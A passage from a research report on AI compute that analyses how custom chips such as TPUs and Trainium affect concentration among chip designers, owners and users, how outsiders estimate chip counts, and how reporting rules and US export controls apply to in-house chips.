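| Huawei and Cambricon | 4% | 16 | 3% | 9 |
| OpenAI, Meta and others | not counted | | 2%, 1% and 1% | 6 |
| Index | | 4,768 | | 3,824 |

The index falls by about a fifth, almost entirely because Nvidia's share falls. The guesses about smaller designers hardly affect the index, because even if one company held the whole 17 percent that Nvidia and Google don't, it would be only about 4,050.

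If Nvidia has a share *n*, Google has a share *g*, and *d* percentage points move from Nvidia to Google, the index changes by

−2*d*(*n* − *g* − *d*).

The result is negative as long as *d* is smaller than the gap between the two companies. That gap was 48 points at the end of 2025, so moving one point from Nvidia to Google would have lowered the index by 94. If Google overtook Nvidia, any further share it took from Nvidia would raise the index.

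Chip design would still be highly concentrated in 2030, with the concentration index at more than twice the 1,800 threshold. If custom chips' share stalled instead, Nvidia would keep about 65 percent of the fleet and the index would stay near 4,600.

### Chip owners

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's compute, while Nvidia GPUs provide most of the compute owned by the other four companies.

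Ownership is still much less concentrated than design, because several large companies share Nvidia's output. Google has about 25 percent and Meta about 11 percent, which leaves 35 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those three had equal shares, the index for owners would be about 1,200, a quarter of the index for designers.

Custom chips account for only part of the rise from 63 to 71 percent. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million H100e sold by the end of March 2024. Google's TPUs made up 13 percent of that total and Amazon's chips about 5 percent. Their combined share rose from 18 percent then to 24 percent by the end of 2025.

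That is an increase of six points, but it would be wrong to credit custom chips with six of the eight points that hyperscalers gained. Without TPUs and Trainium, Google and Amazon would have bought more GPUs. A better method is to separate the two kinds of chip:

1. In early 2024, hyperscalers owned 63 percent of all compute, including the 18 percent that was custom. The other 45 points came from merchant chips, which made up 82 percent of the total, so hyperscalers owned about 55 percent of merchant compute.
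2. At the end of 2025, the same calculation gives 47 points out of 76, or 62 percent of merchant compute.
3. If hyperscalers had still owned only 55 percent of merchant compute in 2025, their overall share would have been 24 + 0.55 × 76 = 66 percent.

The shift to custom chips therefore accounts for about three of the eight points. The other five came from hyperscalers owning a larger share of merchant chips, which are mostly Nvidia GPUs. The early figures are less reliable than the later ones, partly because Epoch AI's data leaves out older TPUs.

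Nvidia's statements support this. According to Epoch AI's list of them, large cloud companies other than Meta provided about 45 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2024 and about 50 percent a year later. Oracle's capital spending also rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, and most of the money went into computing equipment.

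This source of concentration may already be weakening. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers provided slightly more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and Nvidia said its other customers had led growth. In the year to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to those other customers also grew much faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

### Why custom chips could concentrate ownership

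Until the end of 2025, outside companies could not own TPUs or Trainium chips in significant quantities. Epoch AI attributes ownership of all these chips to Google and Amazon, while companies other than the five hyperscalers owned 38 percent of the compute from merchant chips. Replacing GPUs with chips that only their designers own would leave less compute for everyone else to buy.

The cost of designing a chip also favors the largest companies. A $1 billion design program would add $10,000, nearly the price of an Ironwood, to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000. In a run of 2 million, it would add only $500. A university or a small cloud company can't afford to design its own chip, but it can buy a few hundred GPUs.

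Epoch AI notes that Nvidia invests in neoclouds, companies that rent out GPUs, to prevent a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 4 percent of the world total. Nvidia also earned 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue from "sovereign AI", projects to build up computing capacity in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. Despite Nvidia's support for neoclouds, hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less than they do for the same servers.

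Google and Amazon don't have the same incentive, because a neocloud with TPUs or Trainium chips would compete with their own cloud businesses. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that concentrating so much compute in a few companies could determine how fast AI develops.

### How outside sales change the picture

The argument fits 2025 well but is weaker for 2030, because Google has started to sell TPUs. A larger custom share raises the hyperscalers' share of compute only if they own a larger fraction of custom chips than of merchant chips. The table shows the hyperscalers' share of the 2030 fleet if custom chips make up 37 percent of it.

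| Fraction of custom compute that hyperscalers own | If they own 62% of merchant compute | If they own 50% of merchant compute |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 69% |
| Three-quarters | 67% | 59% |
| Half | 58% | 50% |

If hyperscalers keep their current share of merchant compute, their share of all AI compute will fall below today's 71 percent once other companies own more than about 14 percent of custom compute.

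Companies other than the hyperscalers could soon own a large share of custom chips. Epoch AI calculates that the gigawatt of TPUs Broadcom planned to deliver to Anthropic in 2026 is about 600,000 chips, and expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of that year's TPU production. Broadcom's plans for 2027 imply that Anthropic will receive more than half of the TPUs Broadcom ships. A financing company, not Google, will legally own some of these chips and lease them to Anthropic. OpenAI's chips could increase this share further, depending on who buys them. If most of these plans go ahead, custom chips are more likely to reduce the hyperscalers' share of compute ownership than to raise it.

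The buyers would still be very large companies. Few besides Anthropic can order TPUs by the gigawatt. Outside sales could therefore take compute away from hyperscalers without making it easier for a small company or a university to own any.

Smaller customers can rent custom chips instead. クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) reported in November that Google and Amazon were both expanding outside access to their custom chips. In October, Google had introduced TorchTPU, software for running PyTorch programs on TPUs. Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*, describes it as a challenge to Nvidia. Customers who rent TPUs may pay up to 30 percent less than for comparable GPUs. But the owner still sets the price and decides whom to serve when capacity is short, so cheap rentals spread the use of compute more than control over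 it.

### Whether custom chips leave more GPUs for others

Google's purchases don't clearly support another reply to the concentration argument, that every TPU Google installs leaves a GPU for someone else to buy. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's Nvidia fleet grew from about 430,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.2 million a year later. On both dates, that was about 9 percent of all the compute Nvidia had sold, so Google kept buying GPUs as fast as Nvidia's average customer even while its TPU fleet quadrupled. One industry analyst explained that Google didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centers.

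Google would probably have bought far more GPUs without the TPU. Its TPU fleet of 3.7 million H100e equaled more than a quarter of all the compute Nvidia had sold. If Google had tried to buy that much from Nvidia, other customers would have faced longer waits and higher prices.

However, TPUs need the same advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as GPUs. If Google had ordered fewer TPUs, Nvidia could have used some of those parts to make more GPUs, some of which other companies could have bought. TPUs therefore free up fewer GPUs for others than Google avoids buying, and when parts are scarce they may free up almost none.

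### Who uses the compute

Owning chips doesn't always mean deciding what they do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, including research, training and inference:

| Developer | Compute used, H100e | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
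| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

If chips took three months to install, 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent. A concentration index for users would almost certainly be below 1,000, because these five developers add only about 330 points and many smaller users share the remaining compute.

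Google owned a quarter of the world's compute, but its AI laboratory, DeepMind, used only about a tenth of the compute that was running. OpenAI may have used more than DeepMind despite owning almost no chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Gemini. Recommendation systems and other products use some of the rest.

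Google's contracts also limit how quickly it can reclaim compute. In July 2026, 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* reported SemiAnalysis's view that Google had made a structural mistake by promising Anthropic up to a million Ironwoods with no right to take them back. SemiAnalysis argued that this left Google's own researchers short of compute, and ranked Google fifth among AI developers. The shortage may not explain all of Google's decline, since it also lost several leading researchers around then. But the deal is good evidence that a long lease can transfer control of compute from the owner to the user for years.

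Concentration among users is growing quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 and Anthropic's grew almost sixfold, while the world total roughly tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if the two companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and theirs grows a third faster each year than the total, they will have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. They probably can't keep up that pace, because it would eventually require the whole industry to expand much faster.

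Most of this growth would happen whichever chips the two companies used. OpenAI reached its 2025 total mainly with Nvidia GPUs, while Anthropic relied heavily on custom chips. Revenue and access to finance explain both companies' growth better than chip type does.

### Frontier developers and their landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on compute from companies that often compete with them or own shares in them. Google rents compute to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic and develops its own, less advanced models. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. SpaceX rents data centers to Anthropic while its AI division develops the rival model Grok. Oracle and CoreWeave have no competing frontier model.

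These ties can make a landlord more or less willing to supply its tenant. A landlord with its own AI laboratory might keep its newest chips for itself or decline to renew a lease. A landlord that owns shares in its tenant profits when the tenant grows, so it has a reason to keep supplying compute. A contract gives the tenant some protection while it lasts, so the risk is greatest when the tenant needs more capacity or has to renew.

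Losing access would slow the development of new models as well as service to customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Downing puts the company's contracts for TPUs and GPUs at about $800 billion, or 45 years of spending at that rate. Anthropic is evidently planning for a far larger supply, and the contracts bind it as much as they bind its compute providers.

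Custom chips make this dependence worse for a developer that uses only one kind. A company whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs can rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or any of dozens of neoclouds, but one that relies on Trainium can rent only from Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half (35 to 70 percent) of Anthropic's data-center power at the end of 2025. But Anthropic can switch between several kinds of chip, so TPUs and Trainium give it more potential suppliers.

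Designing its own chip gives a developer only limited independence. OpenAI will no longer need Nvidia's or Google's permission to use its own design, but it still needs someone to pay for the chips and someone to house them. If Oracle buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, Oracle is the owner. The design would still give OpenAI one advantage over Oracle, because chips tuned for OpenAI's models would be hard to rent to anyone else.

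Developers would gain more independence by buying chips than by designing them. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. If that remains true, OpenAI and Anthropic could own much of their compute by 2030. But hyperscalers will have an advantage if lenders become more cautious, because they can pay for more of their chips from existing profits.

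### Broadcom and TSMC

The companies that help produce custom chips are more concentrated than the companies that order them. 李 reports a JPMorgan estimate that Broadcom has 80 to 85 percent of the market for custom AI chips, and that Broadcom and Marvell together have about 90 percent. Broadcom's share alone gives this market a concentration index of at least 6,400, compared with 4,768 for accelerator designers. If Broadcom kept 80 percent of the custom chip market and custom chips made up 37 percent of the 2030 fleet, Broadcom would have helped produce about 30 percent of the world's AI compute.

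Broadcom's customers can't easily change suppliers, partly because the company provides more than chip layouts. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom packaging platform that can combine more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon with up to 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Conventional packages of this type reach about 2,500 square millimeters. Broadcom also makes the switches that connect custom chips across a data center, and its newest model entered volume production in March 2026, ahead of Nvidia's competing product.

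Broadcom still has less power over its customers than Nvidia does. Google controls the TPU's architecture, and it has brought in MediaTek and Marvell as alternatives. Broadcom also can't sell a TPU to another company without Google's agreement. Its main influence comes from dividing the scarce parts it has reserved among Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which compete with one another.

Custom chips do not reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC, which makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, these four designers accounted for 96 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's count, which gives chip manufacturing a concentration index of at least 9,200. Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq-based inference chips and SMIC makes some Chinese accelerators, but neither could replace TSMC's output of the most advanced chips. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped production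 in Taiwan would cut off new supplies of both GPUs and custom chips.

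## Tracking compute from outside when fewer chips are sold openly

The world's AI compute could become harder to count if custom chips make up a growing share of it. Nvidia's GPU sales appear in its accounts, and often in news reports or the buyer's accounts too, but Google doesn't have to publish anything about a TPU it installs in its own data center.

Governments already depend on counts by outsiders. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart the growth of AI clusters, and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is known about China's computing infrastructure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents its dataset as a way for policymakers to see who owns large clusters and what those clusters need to run.

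### What an open sale reveals

A company that sells chips openly reports revenue by segment, and its prices are hard to keep secret because it has many customers. Epoch AI found H100 prices, mostly between $20,000 and $40,000, from Nvidia's chief executive, news outlets, analysts and public listings. Public purchases can also reveal prices. Epoch AI used the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer and the number of chips in it, 44,500, to work out that AMD's MI300A costs $6,000 to $7,500.

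Cambricon reveals even more in its annual report, which lists sales of 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for edge devices, which leaves about 110,000 data-center chips. In 2024, one customer accounted for 79 percent of Cambricon's revenue, which fits independent reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of that year's 25,000 data-center chips.

Google's own use of TPUs produces no sales revenue or market price, and it makes Google's GPU purchases harder to estimate. Epoch AI can check its estimates for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia for AI compute. Google's capital spending was about $90 billion in 2025, but a large part went to data centers for TPUs. Amazon had the highest capital spending of any hyperscaler, but its total includes warehouses.

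### The evidence that remains

The TPU estimates are based on design partners' revenue. This method works less well for Trainium, because Amazon does much of the design itself.

**Packaging and memory** supply can be used to check chip counts for all designers at once. Epoch AI estimates the supply of processor wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported monthly capacity, and high-bandwidth memory from suppliers' statements. It then compares this supply with its chip counts, allowing for the months between manufacture and delivery. For Nvidia and AMD, it can also adjust for finished but unsold chips, because both companies report their inventories.

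Supply-chain research can reveal custom chips early. Patel and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis saw large increases in TPU orders in early August 2025 and named Anthropic as a buyer in September, a month before the companies confirmed the deal. But much of this information isn't public. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells quarterly estimates of TPU shipments to subscribers.

Estimates made from outside can also be badly wrong. 龙, in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星*, reports that a survey of suppliers by the bank Mizuho pointed to more than 35 million TPUs in 2028. The bank's own model forecast about 7 million custom chips, and Counterpoint Research expected a total of about 15 million for all the large cloud companies. One critic noted that Mizuho's yearly figures add up to the 50 million TPUs in its memory forecast, but argued that no supply chain could grow that fast.

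**Satellite images and power data** show how quickly a company is building, but not what is inside. SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites building by building from satellite images, says Amazon's Trainium buildings follow the same design as its ordinary cloud data centers of five years earlier. The outside of such a building can't show whether it holds Trainium chips, GPUs or ordinary servers. Epoch AI's 80 percent intervals for individual data centers typically extend a factor of 1.5 in each direction.

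**Company remarks** can resolve some uncertainties and add others. In April 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chip business would have annual sales of roughly $50 billion if it sold that year's production to Amazon's cloud and to outside customers. Digital Applied (2026) notes that this figure is hypothetical, not reported revenue. Dividing it by Amazon's $4,000 cost per Trainium2 would give 12.5 million chips, far more than Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

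### The Trainium2 correction

The best test of these methods came in early 2026. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* launched the public dataset, which initially estimated total Trainium2 deliveries at about 2.5 million chips. The Trainium2 entries had no error range, only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. On February 5, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". On March 23, Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in place of its first estimate, which had been about 1.8 times as high.

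The estimate relied on Project Rainier, the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's published version of the calculation has three steps:

1. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that about 714,000 Trainium2 chips were running in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. Together that is 1.03 million.
2. These two sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips. Dividing by the middle of that range gives 1.33 million for Anthropic.
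3. Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by 75 percent gives 1.8 million in total.

Epoch AI's simulation gives a middle value of 1.9 million and a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of the range, and the original 2.5 million is near the top.

Epoch AI doesn't say which assumption failed, but it seems to have overestimated the number of chips outside the two sites. A total of 2.5 million leaves about 1.5 million chips elsewhere, while Amazon's figure leaves only about 370,000. The two sites therefore held about 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips rather than 41 percent. Anthropic's share was probably larger than Epoch AI had assumed, and Amazon's own use smaller.

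Amazon's statements broadly support the count at the two sites, though it could also have been too high. According to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, Amazon said in late 2025 that Rainier had 500,000 Trainium2 chips and would have a million by the end of the year. Amazon has since said that Claude runs on more than a million.

Two other kinds of evidence pointed to a lower total. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast from packaging data that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times that of 2024, which implies 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of about 1.4 million over the two years. The close match may be partly luck, since packaging happens months before delivery.

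Electricity use would also have raised doubts. Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 needs about 870 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, 2.5 million chips would draw 2.2 gigawatts, more than the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for its whole operation at the end of 2025. To run that many, Amazon would have needed about 1.3 gigawatts of Trainium2 capacity outside the two sites.

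Epoch AI suggests the corrected figure could still be off by perhaps 10 percent, because Amazon said "over 1.4 million" and gave the number on an earnings call five weeks after the end of the year. Amazon's statement refers to Trainium2 alone. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, instead describes the 1.4 million as chips from three generations. That would put the original estimate even further off, but Amazon's own statement is better evidence.

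### How the error grows with the custom share

The mistake added 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e, to a world total of 20 million. If Epoch AI had overestimated Google's TPU fleet by the same factor, the error would have added 1.7 million H100e. Errors in custom chip counts will matter more as the custom share grows.

The calculation below compares the fleet at the end of 2025 with two of the 2030 scenarios from earlier in this report. It gives each group of chips the same percentage error in every year:

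- **Merchant chips, 10 percent.** Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell sales came out about 7 percent below Nvidia's stated totals, measured in H100e.
- **TPUs, 30 percent.** Epoch AI's current range for the TPU fleet extends about 20 percent in each direction, but a single revision in January 2026 raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent.
- **Trainium and other custom chips, 45 percent.** Amazon's figure was 44 percent below Epoch AI's first estimate.

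Let *w* be each group's share of the fleet and *e* its percentage error. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the error in the total is

√((*w*₁*e*₁)² + (*w*₂*e*₂)² + (*w*₃*e*₃)²).

With the end-of-2025 shares in the table below, the three terms are 7.6, 5.4 and 2.7, so the error is 9.7 percent. If every estimate is wrong in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and the terms add up to 15.7 percent.

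| | End of 2025 | 2030, follows the forecasts | 2030, keeps climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant chips | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| TPUs | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| Other custom chips | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Error in total compute, independent errors | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Error in total compute, all in the same direction | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Error in total compute, merchant and custom in opposite directions | Under 1% | 6% | 10% |

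The error in the total grows only modestly if the individual errors are independent. But in the scenario that follows the forecasts, an 11 percent error in the 2030 fleet would be nearly 130 million H100e, about six times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If TPUs became as hard to count as Trainium2 was, the error would rise to 15 percent.

Analysts would overcount every designer's chips if they overestimated TSMC's total packaging capacity and divided all of it among the designers. If they knew the total but assigned some of Google's share to Nvidia, they would count too few Google chips and too many Nvidia chips. Epoch AI mentions that errors in estimates of Google's own TPU and GPU holdings could likewise run in the same direction or in opposite directions, but treats them as independent for simplicity.

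The effect on custom chips' share of compute is the reverse. In the scenario that follows the forecasts, custom chips have 37 percent of compute. That share would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points if the errors were independent, 5 if they were in the same direction, and 10 if they were in opposite directions. Good packaging data could therefore give an accurate world total while leaving a large error in the split between Nvidia and Google.

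### What would make tracking harder

JPMorgan argues that limited supply-chain information about TPUs doesn't show weak demand, 李 reports. Some investors have doubted the orders because of this lack of information, but the bank says they should look at customer agreements, new chip generations and capacity plans instead. Broadcom's long-term supply agreement with Google supports this argument, but even a known revenue schedule wouldn't be enough to work out the number of chips.

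Misjudging Google's share of Broadcom's sales matters more as those sales grow. An error of ten percentage points amounted to $1.3 billion of custom-chip revenue in 2025. Under Broadcom's outlook for 2027, it would amount to $9.4 billion, or about 780,000 TPUs at Ironwood's price.

Broadcom's accounts also leave out MediaTek's TPUs. TrendForce's *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike* reports that both companies have reserved more wafers for the TPU program. An outsider who watches only Broadcom could mistake a shift to MediaTek for a fall in TPU production.

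Outside customers pay different prices for TPUs than Google does, so Epoch AI plans to replace Google's price with an average across all buyers. The difference could be large when a sale includes more than chips. Lenders provided $35 billion for Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs, which is about $58,000 per chip. Dividing that total by the $12,000 module price would give 2.9 million chips, nearly five times too many.

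Bringing more work in-house would cause the opposite error, an undercount. If Google bought the memory itself, for example, anyone who kept dividing Broadcom's revenue by $12,000 would miss more than half the chips.

### What would make it easier

Outside sales also create new records. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its TPU leases and cloud commitments, which neither Google nor Broadcom had to itemize. Jassy has said that Amazon may sell racks of its chips to other companies, which would give Trainium a market price for the first time.

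Very large sites also make chips easier to track. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle alone held about half of all Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, so an accurate count of that campus would make the total much more certain, as long as analysts estimate the rest carefully.

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what chip designers disclose. They can cover TPUs as well as GPUs, since TPUs packaged in Taiwan also have to cross a border to reach an American data center. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. But trade categories describe types of goods, so the records are better at showing where chips go than who designed them.

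Companies increasingly describe their compute in gigawatts, which is a good measure when the type of chip is known. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia GPUs in 2025, and Epoch AI converts the company's 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100e. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, only 6 percent less.

Power capacity is a less precise guide to compute when a company uses several kinds of chips. If Trainium2 made up 80 percent of Anthropic's power instead of 20 percent, Epoch AI's estimate of its compute would fall from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The gap between chip generations is wider. A gigawatt of computing equipment runs about 0.75 million H100e of Trainium2 chips, while a gigawatt for a whole data center can run about 2.4 million H100e of the newest TPUs. Companies also don't always say whether their figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole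 site, which can use 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power. They would remove most of this uncertainty if they disclosed the chip model along with the gigawatts.

### Rules and proposals for reporting compute

Governments could require companies to report such figures, but most existing rules ask about AI models or electricity instead of chips.

| Rule or proposal | What companies report | What it reveals about custom chips |
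|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Location and total computing power of very large clusters | Computing power at each large site, including sites with in-house chips |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the compute used to train them | Size of a training run, but not the size of the fleet |
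| EU rules on data-center energy | Yearly energy use of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Power at each site, but not the type of chip |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Safety plans and serious incidents at developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Almost nothing |
| International chip registry, proposed by researchers in 2024 | Owner of each advanced AI chip | Number and ownership, if the registry covers chips that are never sold openly |

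The US order came closest to measuring the fleet. It covered clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 51,000 H100s, 77,000 Trainium2 chips or 22,000 Ironwoods at their 8-bit speeds. New Carlisle would have been nine times over the threshold. The order didn't specify a number format, and counting 16-bit operations would have doubled the chips needed to reach the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. The reports would have gone to the government, so they wouldn't necessarily have helped the public.

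If the European rules were combined so that a company disclosed the chip models at a site along with the energy data it already reports, regulators could estimate the site's computing power without asking for an exact chip count. A cloud company might still object that this would reveal its plans to competitors.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposes a registry that would let governments follow chips from one owner to the next. A GPU may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a cloud company and later a second-hand buyer, and the registry could record each transfer. In-house chips may change hands only once. A TPU may go from Broadcom to Google and stay there until Google scraps it, so the registry would have to start with the foundry or the design partner. Since TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, its reports could cover most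 custom programs, including those of companies that publish nothing themselves.

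## Judging which chip policies depend on who designs the chips

Governments often try to influence AI through chips, because chips are harder to copy or hide than software and data. Inspectors can count accelerators, which need a building and a power supply, and only a few companies can make them. But chip-based policies have limits. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a vendor loses sight of a GPU once it has shipped. They also name the variety of accelerators as an obstacle to building oversight into hardware.

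A larger custom share could weaken chip policies, because governments could no longer regulate most of the world's compute through Nvidia, and one company might design, own and use a chip without any outside check. It could also strengthen these policies, because in-house chips seldom reach resellers or smugglers and belong to a few large companies that regulators already deal with. Which effect is larger depends on which stage of a chip's life the policy targets.

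### Controls on selling chips

US export controls define an advanced chip mainly by its performance, so they cover TPUs just as they cover GPUs. They measure performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times bits per operation. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that get a lot of performance from a small area of silicon. Google's Ironwood scores about 36,800 and Amazon's Trainium2 about 10,400. Many of Meta's early MTIA chips probably fall below the main threshold, since a chip with a fifth of an H100's speed scores about 3,200.

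The October 2023 rules also require a license for exports to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In practice, controls on sales mostly affect merchant vendors. Nvidia and AMD designed weaker chips, such as the H20 and the MI308X, to comply with the controls, and Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of those chips to Chinese owners. Google and Amazon had sold almost no chips by the end of 2025, so they had no reason to design a version for China.

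*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications in January 2026. Under its conditions, a vendor's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half its shipments to customers for use in the United States. Custom chips could therefore lower the limit for GPUs. If American customers bought a million of a given GPU, the vendor could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If those customers bought TPUs instead of 400,000 of those GPUs, the limit would fall to 300,000.

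So far, demand has mattered more than the limit. Nvidia's H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026), Chinese AI companies were trying by November to rent more Nvidia-based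 computing abroad because they expected tighter rules.

BIS (2026) then announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around limits on shipments by computing remotely. It took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It has two main requirements:

- **Remote access.** An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one.
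- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, and the public can comment until January 19. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

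The 12 million TPP threshold amounts to very few chips. The table uses each chip's highest-scoring number format, except for Rubin, where it uses 8 bits.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million | Cost of those chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 10,400 | 1,150 | $4.6 million |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | |
| Ironwood | 36,800 | 330 | $3.9 million |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | $8.6 million |
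| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | |

Little more than one rack of Rubins is enough to reach the threshold, so any large cloud provider with a serious Chinese AI customer will probably need a license, whichever chips it uses. Because linked sites count together, a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading that customer's work across its network.

The rule should be easier to apply to custom chips that stay with their designer. A GPU may change hands several times before a Chinese tenant uses it, and each seller can say it didn't know about the next step. When Google installs TPUs in its own data center in Singapore, it knows where the chips are and who rents them. As an American company, it also doesn't need the new country license, so for most custom chips the five-country requirement will work as a reporting duty.

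The designer loses this advantage when it sells the chips. If a foreign company bought TPUs and rented them out, Google would know no more about the customers renting them than Nvidia now knows about those renting its GPUs from cloud companies.

The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, because its wording applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Controls on shipments can't do much about a Chinese company that rents a TPU in Iowa, but legal requirements for cloud providers could.

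### Location checks and built-in security

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of it for the House defense bill in June. It would require exported data-center accelerators to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department could accept several kinds of evidence:

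- audits or inventories at the site;
- attestations from an American company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure and continuous control of the chips;
- software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server;
- another method that gives similar confidence.

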